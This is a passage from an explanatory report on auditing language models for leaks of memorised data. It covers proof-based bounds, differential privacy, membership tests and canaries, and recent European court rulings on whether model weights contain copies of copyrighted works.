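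Nanda and colleagues' network for addition modulo 113 shows what proving a transformer correct would involve. The simplest proof is to run all 12,769 possible inputs. Another uses the network's mechanism, which scores each answer by adding five waves. If the waves have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer, 16 places away, scores about 2.6. The network is then right on every pair of numbers as long as nothing else in it can shift any score by more than 1.2. This proof requires a description of the mechanism and a limit on the effect of everything the description leaves out.

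Researchers have proved accuracy bounds in this way for very small transformers, on tasks such as picking the largest of a few numbers. The hospital's model has too many possible inputs to test them all, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000⁴⁰⁰ different notes of 400 tokens. A proof would therefore have to rely on the model's mechanism, which is only partly understood. The autoencoders that Nelson and colleagues trained on Pythia-160M left about 15% to 18% of the squared size of the activations unexplained. A proof would have to assume the worst case for that remainder, and the allowances for error build up from layer to layer. If each layer could double an error, 32 layers could multiply it by more than four billion, which would make the bound useless.

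It is also hard to specify what a privacy proof should prove. "The model never outputs Mrs Aldous's number" is false for almost any language model, because a user can type in the number and ask for it back. Even without such a prompt, a model gives every token some probability, so random sampling will produce her number eventually. A better target would be to prove that the model is hardly more likely to output her number than if it had been trained without her notes. This is close to the definition of differential privacy. Proving it for a finished model requires knowing what the model would have done without the notes, which can't be determined from its weights alone.

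Narrower proofs may be possible sooner. For example, an engineer might prove that a small component copies digits only from the prompt. The reviewer could then rule out one route for a leak and spend testing time on the others.

### After the model goes into use

Any certificate applies only to the version the reviewer tested. If the hospital reviews the weights in January and fine-tunes them again in March, the clean prompts from January provide no bound on the March version. The reviewer should record a cryptographic hash of the weights file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that the hospital can check which version the report covers.

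A differential privacy guarantee withstands changes to the model better. If the hospital compresses or edits the model without using the notes again, the guarantee still applies. If it trains on the notes again, the epsilons add up. Four quarterly models, each with an epsilon of 2, have a combined epsilon of 8 for an attacker who collects them all. For the four-digit PIN, the maximum chance of extraction rises from 0.07% with one model to 30% with all four.

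An auditor who tests a model through an output filter can certify the filtered service while the filter stays on, but not the model's weights. Certifying an edited model requires similar care, because the data that the edit was meant to remove can still be recoverable.

Many outside auditors never get the model's weights, so they can't run probes or patch activations. If the provider supplies internal measurements, they have to trust that the measurements come from the model the public uses. They can still prove that a record leaks and bound the leak rate for the prompts tested, but they can't offer any internal evidence.

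### Can a membership test prove training use?

Suppose a patient believes that a company trained its model on her medical history without permission. She runs a membership test, and her history gets a high score. To treat the score as proof, she needs to know how often her history would score that high on a model trained without it. The company has released only one model, and she can't train another version that leaves out her history, so she can't measure that rate.

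Che and colleagues make this objection precise by proving that no method that only queries the trained model can reliably estimate a membership test's advantage (its hit rate minus its false-alarm rate) for every possible training procedure. The advantage depends on both the model trained with the record and the one trained without it, but only one of these models exists to be queried.

Supporters of membership tests can partly answer this by training shadow models on similar data to provide the missing comparison. This is feasible for the hospital's fine-tuned model, but not for an outsider testing a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train on undisclosed data. Comparing her history with other people's is cheaper, but differences between the texts can produce the same result as membership.

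A canary gives much stronger evidence. Suppose a clinic generates 1,000 random reference numbers, puts one chosen at random in a document, and keeps the other 999 secret. A model that had not trained on the document or a copy of it would have a one in 1,000 chance of ranking the published number first. Few patients will have planted a canary in advance. Extracting a long, unguessable passage from the model is also good evidence, but neither method shows whether the company took the text from the clinic or from another site that had copied it.

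A lack of evidence of training has already affected a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complained that Google had used its articles to train Gemini and had repeated them in the chatbot's answers. In November 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court before it rules, recommended that it decline the questions about training. According to the court, one reason was that there was no evidence that Google had trained its models on the articles. The other was that the publisher's right covers "online use" of press articles, and training is not such a use. But he thought the chatbot's use of articles it retrieves while answering could infringe the publisher's rights in some circumstances.

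### Is memorised text in the weights a copy?

Copyright lawyers are arguing about whether a model that has memorised a text contains a copy of it. The answer could decide whether distributing the weights is itself an infringement. In *The Files are in the Computer*, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue that such a model does contain a copy, in the sense that copyright law uses. On their view, reciting the text is a symptom of memorisation, and the copy was in the model before anyone prompted it.

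European courts have disagreed about whether a generative model contains or is a copy of copyrighted work. *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two decisions from November 2025. A Munich court found that ChatGPT contained a copy of copyrighted song lyrics, in a case brought by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. The High Court in London held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of photographs from the agency Getty Images. The Munich court then applied its reasoning to Suno, a US company whose model generates songs, and Conventus Law reports that the court treated memorisation in the model as reproduction in Germany. The court also compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store a work imperfectly (The Freelance, *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright*, 2026).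 Getty has appealed the London ruling (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*, 2026).

The blog post *Lost in (incidental) memorization* argues against the Munich view. It relies partly on Huang and colleagues' finding that recitation draws on a model's general language abilities, so no single weight corresponds to a work. It also cites an estimate that language models store about 3.6 bits per weight, or 450 megabytes for a billion-weight model, far less than the text they train on. At that capacity, a model couldn't store all its training text, but it could still store a copy of one song. It also matters little that the text is spread over many weights if a simple prompt brings it back.

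US courts have not yet decided the question. Lemley and Cooper expect courts to find a copy only where the work is easy to extract, though they consider that result unsatisfying as policy. In the EU, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) also discusses the status of the trained model, but describes some of its views on such hypothetical matters as provisional. Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* (2026) lists the case as still under deliberation.

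If courts adopt the test that Lemley and Cooper expect, extraction results will matter more than any map of the weights. An expert witness would have to show how many prompts it takes to recover the work and how much of the text the prompts supply. The hospital's reviewer makes the same measurements for a patient's note.
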